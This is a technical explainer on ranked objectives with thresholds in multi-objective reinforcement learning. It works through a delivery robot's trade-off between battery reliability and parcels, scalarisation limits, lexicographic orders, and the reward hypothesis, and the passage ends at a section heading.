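# Ranked objectives with thresholds in reinforcement learning, and their use in risk-sensitive learning

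## Several objectives in reinforcement learning: the robot with a battery

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The standard form of the problem uses a single number for the reward at each step, but many practical tasks have several objectives. For example, a delivery robot should deliver many parcels without running its battery flat. The usual approach is to train the agent on a weighted sum of the objectives. An alternative, called thresholded lexicographic ordering, is to rank the objectives and set a threshold for each except the last. The agent first secures the required level of the most important objective, and only then does the next one count. This method also provides a way of learning that keeps the probability of a disaster below a fixed limit.

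### The standard problem, with one reward

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$. For the robot, a state might consist of its position, the parcels still on board and the remaining battery charge, and the actions might be to drive, to hand over a parcel or to plug in. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

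A policy, usually written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities of its actions. A deterministic policy always picks one action in a given state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some time $t$ onwards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$:

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward delayed by ten more steps counts about a third as much. A task that ends after a fixed time, such as one working shift, doesn't need discounting, so $\gamma$ can be 1.

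Because the world is partly random, we judge a policy by its expected return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function, or Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An agent that has the Q-function of an optimal policy can act optimally without knowing the transition probabilities, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

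Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates this optimal Q-function from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step, in which it took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and landed in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one, which consists of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap the agent closes. Suppose the table holds 4 for "drive on" at some street corner, the robot drives on and earns a reward of 1, the best entry at the next corner is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The fresher estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, the gap is 6, and the entry rises from 4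 to 4.6. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, gives the condition under which the table converges to the right values: while it learns, the agent must keep a positive probability of trying every action in every state. (The standard proofs also ask that $\alpha$ shrink at a suitable rate.)

The update works because returns are sums, so the value of a state splits into the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This recursion is the Bellman equation, and Roijers and colleagues warn that some ways of combining several objectives break it. Having a single reward also guarantees that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, so an agent gains nothing by choosing its actions at random.

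### From one reward to a vector of rewards

The multi-objective version of the problem changes only the reward function, which now returns a vector with one number for each objective. The expected return of a policy is therefore also a vector, $\mathbf{V}^\pi = (V_1^\pi, \dots, V_n^\pi)$, called the value vector. The robot could receive a parcel reward of 1 for each delivery, and a battery reward at the end of the shift of 1 if the battery has lasted and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, its expected parcel return is the average number of parcels delivered per shift, and its expected battery return is the probability that the battery lasts.

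For a given starting point, two single numbers always compare: one is larger, or they tie. Vectors offer only a weaker comparison. A policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates a policy $\pi'$ when it is at least as good in every objective and strictly better in at least one:

$$V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for all } i, \quad\text{and}\quad V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'} \text{ for some } j.$$

The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. If more of each objective is always better, nobody needs the policies outside it. But dominance is only a partial order, so some policies can't be compared. If one policy delivers more parcels and another has the safer battery, neither dominates, even if one difference is tiny and the other is huge. Such pairs become more common as the number of objectives grows. For two value vectors whose entries are independent random draws, the chance that either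 dominates the other is one half with two objectives and one sixteenth with five. Real objectives often conflict, as when extra deliveries drain the battery, and then the chance is even lower. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, conclude that nobody can determine an optimal policy here without further information about how to prioritise the objectives.

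Weights are the most common way of supplying that information. Linear scalarisation turns the value vector into one number, the weighted sum

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi = w_1 V_1^\pi + \dots + w_n V_n^\pi,$$

and the best policy is the one with the largest sum. Its great convenience is that a weighted sum of returns equals the return of the weighted rewards. A designer can therefore weight the rewards at each step, hand the agent the resulting single number and run ordinary Q-learning. A robot whose designer sets the battery weight at 40 gets 1 point for each parcel and 40 points at the end of the shift if the battery has lasted.

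If all the weights are positive, the policy with the largest weighted sum is on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a larger sum. The converse is not always true. There may be policies on the front that no choice of weights selects, so a designer can't always reach the policy they want by adjusting the weights.

### Three policies, and no weight that selects B

An invented example shows that the converse fails. Suppose the delivery robot has exactly three policies to choose from, with these values per shift:

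| Policy | Probability that the battery lasts | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 6 |
| B | 0.96 | 7 |
| C | 0.80 | 14 |

Policy A is cautious and often goes back to the charger. C delivers more than twice as much, and the battery dies in one shift out of five. B gives up three percentage points of A's reliability for one more parcel. None of the three dominates another, because each step from A to B to C loses reliability and gains parcels. All three are on the Pareto front. (A would dominate a fourth policy with values of 0.90 and 5, and that policy could go straight into the bin.)

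Now give parcels a weight of 1 and survival of the battery a weight of $w$. Fixing the parcel weight at 1 loses nothing, since dividing both weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of the policies as it was. The only case it leaves out is a parcel weight of zero, and then A wins on survival alone. The scores are

$$A: 0.99w + 6, \qquad B: 0.96w + 7, \qquad C: 0.80w + 14.$$

B beats A when $0.96w + 7 > 0.99w + 6$, which simplifies to $1 > 0.03w$, so $w$ must be below about 33.3. If survival weighs more than that, A's extra reliability outweighs B's extra parcel.

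B beats C when $0.96w + 7 > 0.80w + 14$, which simplifies to $w > 7/0.16 = 43.75$. If the weight on survival is lower than that, C's seven extra parcels outweigh its worse battery record.

No number is both below 33.3 and above 43.75, so no weight makes B the best policy. Here are the scores for a few weights:

| Weight on survival | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 30.0 | C |
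| 30 | 35.7 | 35.8 | 38.0 | C |
| 40 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 46.0 | C |
| 45 | 50.55 | 50.2 | 50.0 | A |
| 60 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 62.0 | A |

The choice jumps from C to A at a weight of about 42.1 and never stops at B on the way.

The reason is visible in a plot with survival probability on the horizontal axis and parcels on the vertical axis. C is at the upper left, A is at the lower right, and B is close to A, slightly to its left and slightly higher. At B's survival probability of 0.96, a straight line from C to A has a height of about 7.26 parcels. B is at 7, just below the line, so the Pareto front curves inwards there. Choosing a weight is like setting the slope of a ruler, moving it in from the upper right at that slope, and taking the first policy it touches. Whatever the slope, the ruler touches A or C before B.

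This can happen even when B is a good policy. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but a smaller total amount. The owner may well prefer the mixed site because it keeps two groups of clients at least partly satisfied, but there may be no pair of mineral prices at which a weighted sum selects it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a deterministic policy can be Pareto optimal without being best for any weights, although an agent that may randomise between policies can fill in the dent in the Pareto front. *Position* (2025) works through an example from optimisation with penalties that has the same structure as the robot's. Every fixed penalty leads either to a solution that violates the requirement, as C would, or to one that exceeds it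 and does worse on the main objective than necessary, as A does.

Experiments also show the gap, though less clearly than the algebra does. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that, in small discrete environments, Q-learning with eleven different weight settings missed solutions in the concave parts of the Pareto front. Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps sets of undominated value vectors instead of one number, found most of them. The shape of the front probably doesn't fully explain this result, because Chebyshev scalarisation, a nonlinear score that can in principle reach solutions in the concave parts, also left large gaps. This was partly because, during training, the agent lost solutions it had already found.

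### A required level instead of a weight

Even where a suitable weight exists, the designer still has to find it. In the robot example, a weight of 42 means that one percentage point of battery reliability is worth 0.42 of a parcel, and the robot then follows C. At 0.43 of a parcel, it follows A, delivers eight fewer parcels and almost never gets stranded. It is hard to imagine a designer whose preferences are that precise. Dornheim lists this sensitivity among the practical drawbacks of linear methods, because a small change in the preferences can cause a huge change in the policy.

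Weights are hard to set partly because of the units. If all the objectives come down to money, prices can serve as weights. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the objectives are more often things like money, time and carbon emissions, which have no common measure, and that setting the weights takes considerable domain knowledge and preliminary work. Roijers and colleagues add, from decision analysis, that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives.

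In practice, engineers often guess the weights. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a water reservoir with a power plant, where engineers put a large penalty on floods, a reward on electricity and a smaller penalty on unmet demand for irrigation. They train the agent, look at what it does, change the numbers and train again. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind because it stops at the first acceptable policy, without showing how much better another might have been. Outcomes also need not change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for electricity may not double the electricity produced. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) adds that rewards tuned this way can overfit to one algorithm and its settings, so their ranking there is a poor guide to how they will do under another.

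Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well guessing penalty weights works as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoiding an empty energy store 99% of the time. They penalized each kind of lapse and tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times it. With the marker requirement alone, every penalty size gave a policy that met the requirement, and many also gave good navigation. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both and still did the task well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did. Suitable weights may still exist, since a finer grid or longer training might have turned some up. But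 each added requirement multiplied the number of training runs by seven, and fewer of them succeeded.

Alternatively, we can require that the robot's battery last with a probability of at least 0.95, and then choose the policy that delivers the most parcels among those that meet this requirement. C fails because its probability is only 0.80. A and B both pass, and we choose B because it delivers seven parcels while A delivers six.

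A designer may well find the 0.95 easier to state than a weight, because it concerns one objective in that objective's own units. It means at most one stranded robot in twenty shifts. Whoever has to fetch the robots can judge that figure without deciding what a parcel is worth, and the operator can check it afterwards by counting. It also does not have to be exact, since any required level above 0.80 and up to 0.96 selects B. Some levels are harder to set. Roy and colleagues mention experiments with simulated bodies in which the researchers first had to train an agent without limits to learn what range of costs was typical. They themselves limited only how often a behaviour occurs, since a frequency always lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to understand.

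## Ways of ordering value vectors, and when one reward can express them

Requiring the battery to last with a probability of at least 0.95 picks out policy B, but it doesn't determine how A compares with C or what the robot should do if no policy reaches 0.95. A learning agent needs both answers because most of the policies it tries while learning are bad, and it has to rank them against each other. This requires a rule that compares any two value vectors, and researchers have proposed several.

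### Strict ranking and ranking with thresholds

The lexicographic order works like the order of words in a dictionary. We compare two value vectors on the most important objective and go on to the next one only if they tie. Formally, $\mathbf{u}$ ranks above $\mathbf{v}$ when there is a position $k$ such that

$$u_i = v_i \text{ for all } i<k, \quad\text{and}\quad u_k > v_k.$$

When the battery comes first, policies A, B and C have first entries of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.80, so A ranks above B and B above C. No two policies tie on the battery, so this ranking holds however many parcels each delivers.

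The thresholded lexicographic order adds one step. Before comparing, we cut off every objective except the last at its threshold $\tau_i$, so that everything above the threshold counts the same. Then $\mathbf{u}$ ranks above $\mathbf{v}$ when there is a position $k$ such that

$$\min(u_i,\tau_i) = \min(v_i,\tau_i) \text{ for all } i<k, \quad\text{and}\quad \min(u_k,\tau_k) > \min(v_k,\tau_k),$$

where $\tau_n = \infty$ because the last of the $n$ objectives has no threshold. With a threshold of 0.95 on the battery, the robot's vectors become (0.95, 6), (0.95, 7) and (0.80, 14). A and B now tie on the battery, B wins on parcels, and C is last. The full ranking is B, A, C.

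*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) already used a cut-off of this kind, in a problem where a hungry ass stands between two plates of food. Whenever the ass goes to one plate, someone may steal the other. If it puts preventing theft above everything else, it stays in the middle and starves. The paper therefore puts food first, cuts it off at the amount the ass needs to stay alive, and minimises thefts among the policies that reach this amount. Without the cut-off, two policies would rarely provide exactly the same amount of food, so thefts would hardly ever affect which one is preferred.

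If the robot's threshold is raised to 0.995, none of its three policies reaches it. The cut-off then has no effect, and A ranks first because it comes closest. If 0.995 is a plain constraint instead, the problem has no solution, and the designer needs a further rule for that case. Tercan and Prabhu observe that the order of importance among several thresholds affects which policy is best only when no policy can meet them all at once.

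### Slack, measured from the best

A threshold is a fixed level. Slack is a limit relative to the best achievable value, and Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, built it into decision processes with ranked objectives. With a slack of $\delta_1$ on the first objective, we keep the policies with

$$V_1^\pi \ge \max_{\pi'} V_1^{\pi'} - \delta_1$$

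and choose among them by the second objective, again with slack if there is a third. The robot's best battery value is 0.99. With a slack of 0.04 the limit is 0.95, A and B remain, and B wins on parcels. (Wray and colleagues apply the slack to single actions while they compute values, which is a matter for the next section.) Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with a traveller. Someone who thinks in thresholds wants to arrive within 30 minutes, and someone who thinks in slack wants to be at most 20% slower than the fastest possible trip.

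The two rules can select different policies when conditions change. Suppose cold weather lowers the reliability of every policy by ten percentage points, leaving A at 0.89, B at 0.86 and C at 0.70. With a slack of 0.04, the slack rule still selects B. No policy now meets the threshold of 0.95, so the thresholded order selects A. The better choice of rule depends on where the 0.95 came from. If the operator has one van and can rescue only one robot in twenty shifts, cold weather doesn't raise that capacity, so the threshold describes the operator's needs better.

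Unlike thresholds, slack can't serve as a rule for comparing policies two at a time. Suppose two policies count as tied on the battery whenever their values are within 0.04 of each other, and add a policy E with values of 0.93 for the battery and 8 for parcels. B then beats A on parcels, E beats B on parcels, and A beats E on the battery, so the comparisons form a cycle. Measuring slack from the best battery value avoids the cycle, but the choice then depends on which other policies are available. With a slack of 0.03, the limit is 0.96 and the robot follows B. Adding a policy of never leaving the charger, with values of 1.00 and 0, raises the limit to 0.97. B no longer qualifies, so the robot switches to A rather than to the new policy.

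### Rankings that change with the state, and rankings with gaps

So far the battery has always come first, but Wray and colleagues also let the ranking depend on the state. They divide the states into groups and give each group its own order of the objectives, which they call conditional lexicographic preferences. Their example is a car that can drive itself on larger roads. The first priority is to avoid manual driving when the driver is tired and to arrive quickly when the driver is alert, though an alert driver can spare a few seconds to use a road where the car drives itself. They tested this on street maps of ten cities, with a 0.1 chance that the driver becomes tired and a slack of ten seconds on travel time. In the policy they show for streets near Boston Common, the alert driver takes the direct route and the tired driver takes a longer one where the car drives itself.

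For the delivery robot, a designer might put the battery first at night, when nobody can fetch a stranded robot, and parcels first by day. If the whole shift falls in one period, a strict ranking selects A for the night and C for the day. If the state moves from one group to another partway, as when a car's driver tires, the best actions in the alert states depend on what the car will do in the tired ones. Wray and colleagues show that their algorithm computes a policy that is a Nash equilibrium with each group of states as a player, so no group can do better by changing only its own actions. Such a policy may not be the best overall, because in some games another combination of choices would be better for every player.

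A designer may also be unable or unwilling to rank every pair of objectives. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this case at nuTonomy, a maker of self-driving cars, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They define a rule as a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of rules, ranked by priority, in which some pairs may be left unranked. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less.

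Their example has a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories. The obstacle blocks the car on trajectory $a$. The car stays in its lane on $b$ but passes too close to the obstacle. It keeps its distance on $c$ and $d$ but crosses the lane boundary, and $d$ is longer than $c$. The top rule is to avoid getting blocked, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. Lane keeping and clearance from obstacles rank between them, with neither above the other. So $c$ is better than $d$, and both $b$ and $d$ are better than $a$, but $b$ can't be compared with $c$ or $d$. If the designer later ranks lane keeping above clearance, $b$ becomes the best trajectory, and if the designer ranks them the other way, $c$ does. The designer can also leave the two rules unranked and let the planning software choose either $b$ or $c$.

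Censi and colleagues note that a rulebook with a complete ranking gives the ordinary lexicographic order. Suppose we measure violation of one rule by a policy's rate of stranding and violation of another by its undelivered parcels. If neither rule has priority, A, B and C are all incomparable, as they were under Pareto dominance. Giving the stranding rule priority selects A. A rulebook can also include thresholds, because a measure of violation can stay at zero up to a limit. For example, the shortfall below 0.95, $\max(0,\ 0.95 - V_1)$, is zero for A and B and 0.15 for C, and making this the top rule selects B. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out any notion of an infeasible problem, because a car whose options are all catastrophic still has to take the least catastrophic one. Similarly, the thresholded order still selects the least bad policy when the robot's threshold is 0.995.

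### One vector compares, a whole policy may not

The lexicographic order is total on vectors, meaning that of any two different vectors, one ranks higher. The thresholded version is also total, but it can leave two different vectors tied. However, a policy has a value vector in every state, and it may rank above another policy in one state and below it in another. Suppose that from the depot, policy $\pi$ has values (0.99, 6) and policy $\pi'$ has (0.98, 7), while from the far end of town they have (0.90, 5) and (0.92, 4). Under the lexicographic order, $\pi$ is better from the depot and $\pi'$ is better from the far end of town. Gabor and colleagues point out that the order on value functions over all states is therefore only partial.

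Single rewards have the same problem, but it does no harm there because a single policy is always best in every state. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that strict lexicographic orders also have a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, if the problem is finite and every objective discounts the future. They contrast this with problems that have plain constraints, where the best policy can depend on the starting state and may have to choose some actions at random. The issue doesn't arise for the robot's three policies, since their values all refer to the start of a shift.

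### Objections to putting one objective first

Under a strict ranking, the smallest gain in the first objective outweighs any loss in the second. If the robot can stay on its charger all shift, with values of 1.00 and 0, a strict ranking selects this over A, so the robot delivers nothing in order to avoid one stranding in a hundred shifts. Wray and colleagues call strict priority too rigid because it rules out taking a minimal risk for a large saving. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend it for critical safety requirements, but concede that it is appropriate only where the objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

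A threshold answers much of this objection. With a threshold of 0.95, staying on the charger ties with A and B on the battery and loses on parcels. But below the threshold, an improvement from 0.949 to 0.950 still outweighs any number of parcels. A designer who would refuse that trade has either set the threshold too high or should weight the objectives against each other instead of ranking them.

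The second objection is that exact ties hardly ever occur in a random world, so under a strict ranking the lower objectives almost never affect the choice. Learning makes this worse because the agent compares estimates, which differ even when the true values are equal. To tell a reliability of 0.9900 from one of 0.9901 by counting, the robot would need several million shifts under each policy, and it would then ignore the parcels when choosing between them. Some problems do have real ties. In a small grid world that Shakerinava and colleagues use as an illustration, going left and going right from one square are equally safe, so the agent can take the side with more reward. Many routes to a goal may also reach it with certainty and differ only in time. Elsewhere, ties have to be created with a threshold, such as the cut-off on the ass's food, or with slack.

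A small change in a threshold can change which policy the robot follows. Raising it from 0.960 to 0.961 switches the robot from B to A, which delivers one fewer parcel per shift. The designer asked for only one fewer stranding per thousand shifts, although the switch in fact prevents about 30. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 cuts deliveries from 14 parcels to 7. Measurement error can also change the choice if the threshold is exactly 0.96. After 1,000 test shifts, the standard error of B's reliability is about 0.006, and B will seem to miss the threshold about half the time.

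Any rule that picks one policy from a short list has to jump somewhere, though. The weighted sum jumped straight from C to A. With thresholds, a designer can see in advance that the choice will be C up to 0.80, B from there up to 0.96, and A above that. Letting the robot pick a policy at random before each shift removes the jumps. The best way to reach 0.960 is then to follow A about 84% of the time and C otherwise, which averages 7.26 parcels. At 0.961 the average is 7.22. Some operators won't accept this, because on 16% of shifts the robot runs a policy that strands it one time in five.

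Finally, somebody has to choose the threshold, just as somebody has to choose a weight. A strict ranking involves the same choice, since it amounts to a threshold set so high that no policy passes it. Often the level comes from outside, such as from a regulation, a service contract or, for the ass, the food it needs to survive. Censi and colleagues suggest that priorities between conflicting driving rules should ideally come from national regulation after public debate. They would let the car learn lesser parameters from data, such as how much room to leave beside an obstacle, but keep the safety rules fixed at a higher priority so that bad data can't override them.

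### When a large weight is enough

Ordinary Q-learning uses a single reward, so it would be convenient to find one that reproduces the ranking. This is easy for a strict ranking of three policies. Any weight above 43.75 on the battery puts the weighted sums in the same order as the strict ranking, with A first, B second and C third.

The same trick works for any finite list of policies. Let $d$ be the smallest gap in the first objective between two policies that differ there, and $D$ the largest gap in the second objective. If

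$$w > D/d,$$

no advantage in the second objective can make up for a disadvantage in the first. For the robot $d$ is 0.03 and $D$ is 8, so any weight above 267 is certain to work. (This is cruder than 43.75, but it takes only two numbers to find.) A decision process with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies of the usual kind, so there is always such a weight for them. It may be enormous, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states and the smallest gap can be minute. With a weight of a billion on the battery, small errors in the estimated reliability would probably drown out the parcels altogether.

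The thresholded ranking B, A, C is another matter. No weight puts B first, and a larger one just favours A more. What does work is to cut off the battery value before weighting it:

$$w \cdot \min(V_1^\pi,\ 0.95) + V_2^\pi.$$

Any weight above 53.3 now gives the order B, A, C. But the formula applies its cutoff to an expected return, which is an average over many shifts, so it doesn't split into rewards that the robot could receive step by step. The designer therefore can't use it directly as the reward in Q-learning.

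When there are infinitely many vectors, even a strict lexicographic ranking may be impossible to express with a single number. This result is usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose a function $U$ gave every point of the plane a real number, with higher numbers for points that rank higher lexicographically. For each $x$, the point $(x,1)$ ranks above $(x,0)$, so the interval between $U(x,0)$ and $U(x,1)$ contains a rational number. The intervals for different values of $x$ don't overlap, because every point with the larger $x$ ranks above every point with the smaller. So each real $x$ would have its own rational number. But there are more real numbers than rational ones, so no such $U$ exists.

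The robot has this problem as soon as it can choose between policies at random, because its possible value vectors then fill the triangle between A, B and C. Suppose reliability has a weight of 1,000. One mixture of A and B has a reliability of 0.9700 and delivers 6.67 parcels, while a mixture of A and C has a reliability of 0.9699 and delivers 6.85. The strict ranking puts the first mixture higher, but the weighted sum puts the second higher, because it loses 0.1 points on reliability and gains 0.18 on parcels. Any larger weight also misorders some pair of mixtures whose reliabilities are closer together. A still correctly comes first, because a weighted sum over a triangle is highest at a corner, and only the ranking of the other points can be wrong.

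### Preferences without a break-even point

Decision theory explains which feature of a strict ranking causes the trouble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and set out four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$ also prefers $p$ to $r$.
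- Independence: someone who prefers $p$ to $q$ also prefers a coin toss between $p$ and $r$ to the same toss between $q$ and $r$.
- Continuity: if $q$ lies between $p$ and $r$ in preference, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if they amount to maximising the expected value of a single number, the utility.

A strict ranking violates continuity. For example, a shift might end with seven parcels delivered, with six delivered, or with the robot stranded. Continuity requires some probability of stranding at which a gamble between seven parcels and a stranded robot is exactly as good as a certain six parcels. Someone who puts the battery strictly first has no such break-even point, because they prefer the certain six parcels at any risk above zero and the seven parcels at zero risk.

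In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved a theorem about preferences that need not satisfy continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues state it, preferences satisfy the other three axioms if and only if they amount to comparing vectors of expected utilities lexicographically. The theorem leaves open how many entries the vectors have, so Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Safety First, which says that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If continuity holds among the safe outcomes, two entries are enough. The first is minus the probability of the disaster, and the second ranks lotteries that have the same probability of disaster.

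They then carry this over to sequences of events, assuming that past events don't alter preferences about the future. If a harmless event $e$ comes before a future $\tau$, and $e$ doesn't end the run, the two utilities are

$$u_1(e\cdot\tau) = u_1(\tau), \qquad u_2(e\cdot\tau) = \big(1+u_1(\tau)\big)\, r(e) + \gamma(e)\, u_2(\tau).$$

Because $u_1$ is minus the probability of disaster, the factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. A reward along the way counts only in proportion to that probability. This scheme is more severe than adding up all the parcels, because parcels that the robot delivers before it is stranded are worth nothing.

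Thresholds break independence as well as continuity. At a threshold of 0.95, B ranks above A. A fair coin toss between A and C gives a reliability of 0.895 and 10 parcels, and one between B and C gives 0.88 and 10.5 parcels. Both mixtures miss the threshold, so the more reliable one, A with C, ranks higher. Mixing each option with C in the same proportion has reversed the preference, which independence rules out. Hausner's theorem therefore doesn't cover the thresholded order. No vector of expected utilities under a plain lexicographic comparison reproduces it, however many entries the vector has and however much of the history the rewards depend on.

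### What a single reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of the expected sum of one reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly what a preference has to satisfy for this to be true. The four axioms guarantee a utility for each whole history, but the reward for a step might then depend on everything that came before. For a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom. Write $t\cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with the step $t$ placed in front of it. For some discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, a person must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

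$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

In effect, putting a step in front of both lotteries shrinks the preference between them by the factor $\gamma(t)$. If $\gamma(t)=1$ and two histories are equally likely, it doesn't matter which of them gets the extra step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, both depending only on the latest step, such that the utility of a history $h$ with $t$ in front is

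$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

They also show that maximising one reward under a constraint on another can violate both independence and continuity, as the robot's threshold does.

A task can fail the fifth axiom even when it has no ranked objectives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct one if so. For example, suppose a robot passes two chargers on every shift and should plug in at exactly one of them, no matter which. Let the reward for plugging in be $x$ at the first charger and $y$ at the second, and let passing by earn nothing. The two good policies earn $x$ and $y$, and the two bad ones earn $0$ and $x+y$. Both pairs have the same total, so the good policies can't each earn more than both bad ones. An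 ordinary reward can express the task if the state also records whether the robot has already charged.

Changing what the state records doesn't solve the problem for a threshold on an average, which conflicts with independence regardless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They consider rules that order policies by their expected returns under several reward functions. They prove that if a single Markov reward gives the same order of all policies in an environment, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So if no weighted sum can express an ordering, no other reward defined on the same states and actions can either. Skalse and Abate compare this result to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

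Strict lexicographic order falls outside this class whenever at least two of the rewards vary across policies and rank them in ways that are neither identical nor exactly opposite. A rule called ConSat matches the thresholded order for two objectives, except that it treats two policies as tied if they miss the threshold by the same amount. ConSat also falls outside the class unless every policy reaches the threshold, no policy exceeds it, or the two rewards rank all policies alike.

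This is consistent with the large weight that made A the winner, because Skalse and Abate ask for the correct order of all policies, including those that act at random, and not only for the correct winner. They find that getting only the winner right is trivial, since any deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. A designer who knew policy B step by step could reward the robot for doing what B does, but would then have no need for learning. They require the whole order because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so its reward must also rank the mediocre ones correctly. That reason is fair, but the requirement is strict. A reward that misorders only policies of nearly equal reliability, as a weight of 1,000 does, could work quite well in practice. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose when a single reward only approximates the order.

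### Whether one reward is enough

These theorems bear on a dispute about reward and intelligence. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). According to Skalse and Abate, Vamplew's group argued from biological evidence, feasibility and safety that agents with several rewards are a better foundation for general intelligence. Shakerinava and colleagues cite Vamplew's group for the point that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour in safety-critical settings.

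The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues make a claim about where abilities come from, which theorems about the ordering of policies don't refute. An agent with one reward might well learn to balance many aims in order to maximize that reward. The theorems concern whether a designer can write down what they want as one reward, which depends on the ranking. For strict priority, a large enough weight makes the right policy the best one, though it causes some numerical trouble. For a threshold there may be no such weight, as with B. Shakerinava and colleagues allow that a simpler single reward may suffice for a particular task when the environment is known and fixed. But reinforcement learning is mostly for environments that the designer doesn't know in advance.

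A defender of single rewards can also argue that a preference which breaks independence is a bad preference. This objection has some merit. Suppose a coin toss before the shift decides whether the robot must follow C (heads) or may choose between A and B (tails). Before the toss, neither plan can reach the threshold of 0.95, so the better plan is to follow A on tails, which gives an overall reliability of 0.895 instead of 0.88. Once the coin lands on tails, 0.95 is within reach and the robot prefers B. It therefore abandons its plan, although it has learned nothing that the plan didn't already allow for.

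The reply is that the threshold is a limit on the operator's whole record, including the shifts on which the coin came up heads. On this view, the robot should stick to A on tails. But then the right action depends on what would have happened on heads, and the robot's current state contains no information about that.

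## Dynamic programming and Q-learning with thresholds

Dynamic programming and Q-learning both rely on the Bellman equation, but dynamic programming is older and requires known transition probabilities. It starts with any guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the states that action leads to, until the values stop changing. With ranked objectives, the values are vectors and "best" means highest in the lexicographic order. It isn't obvious that the values still converge, or that they are the values of the best policy if they do.

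L. G. Mitten in 1964 and M. J. Sobel in 1975 replaced numerical returns with a preference relation over partial policies, which are plans for part of the process. According to Wray and colleagues, Mitten's theory covers processes with a fixed number of steps, and Sobel extended it to processes that never end. Gabor and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 1998, using the hungry ass as their main example.

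### The ass as a decision process

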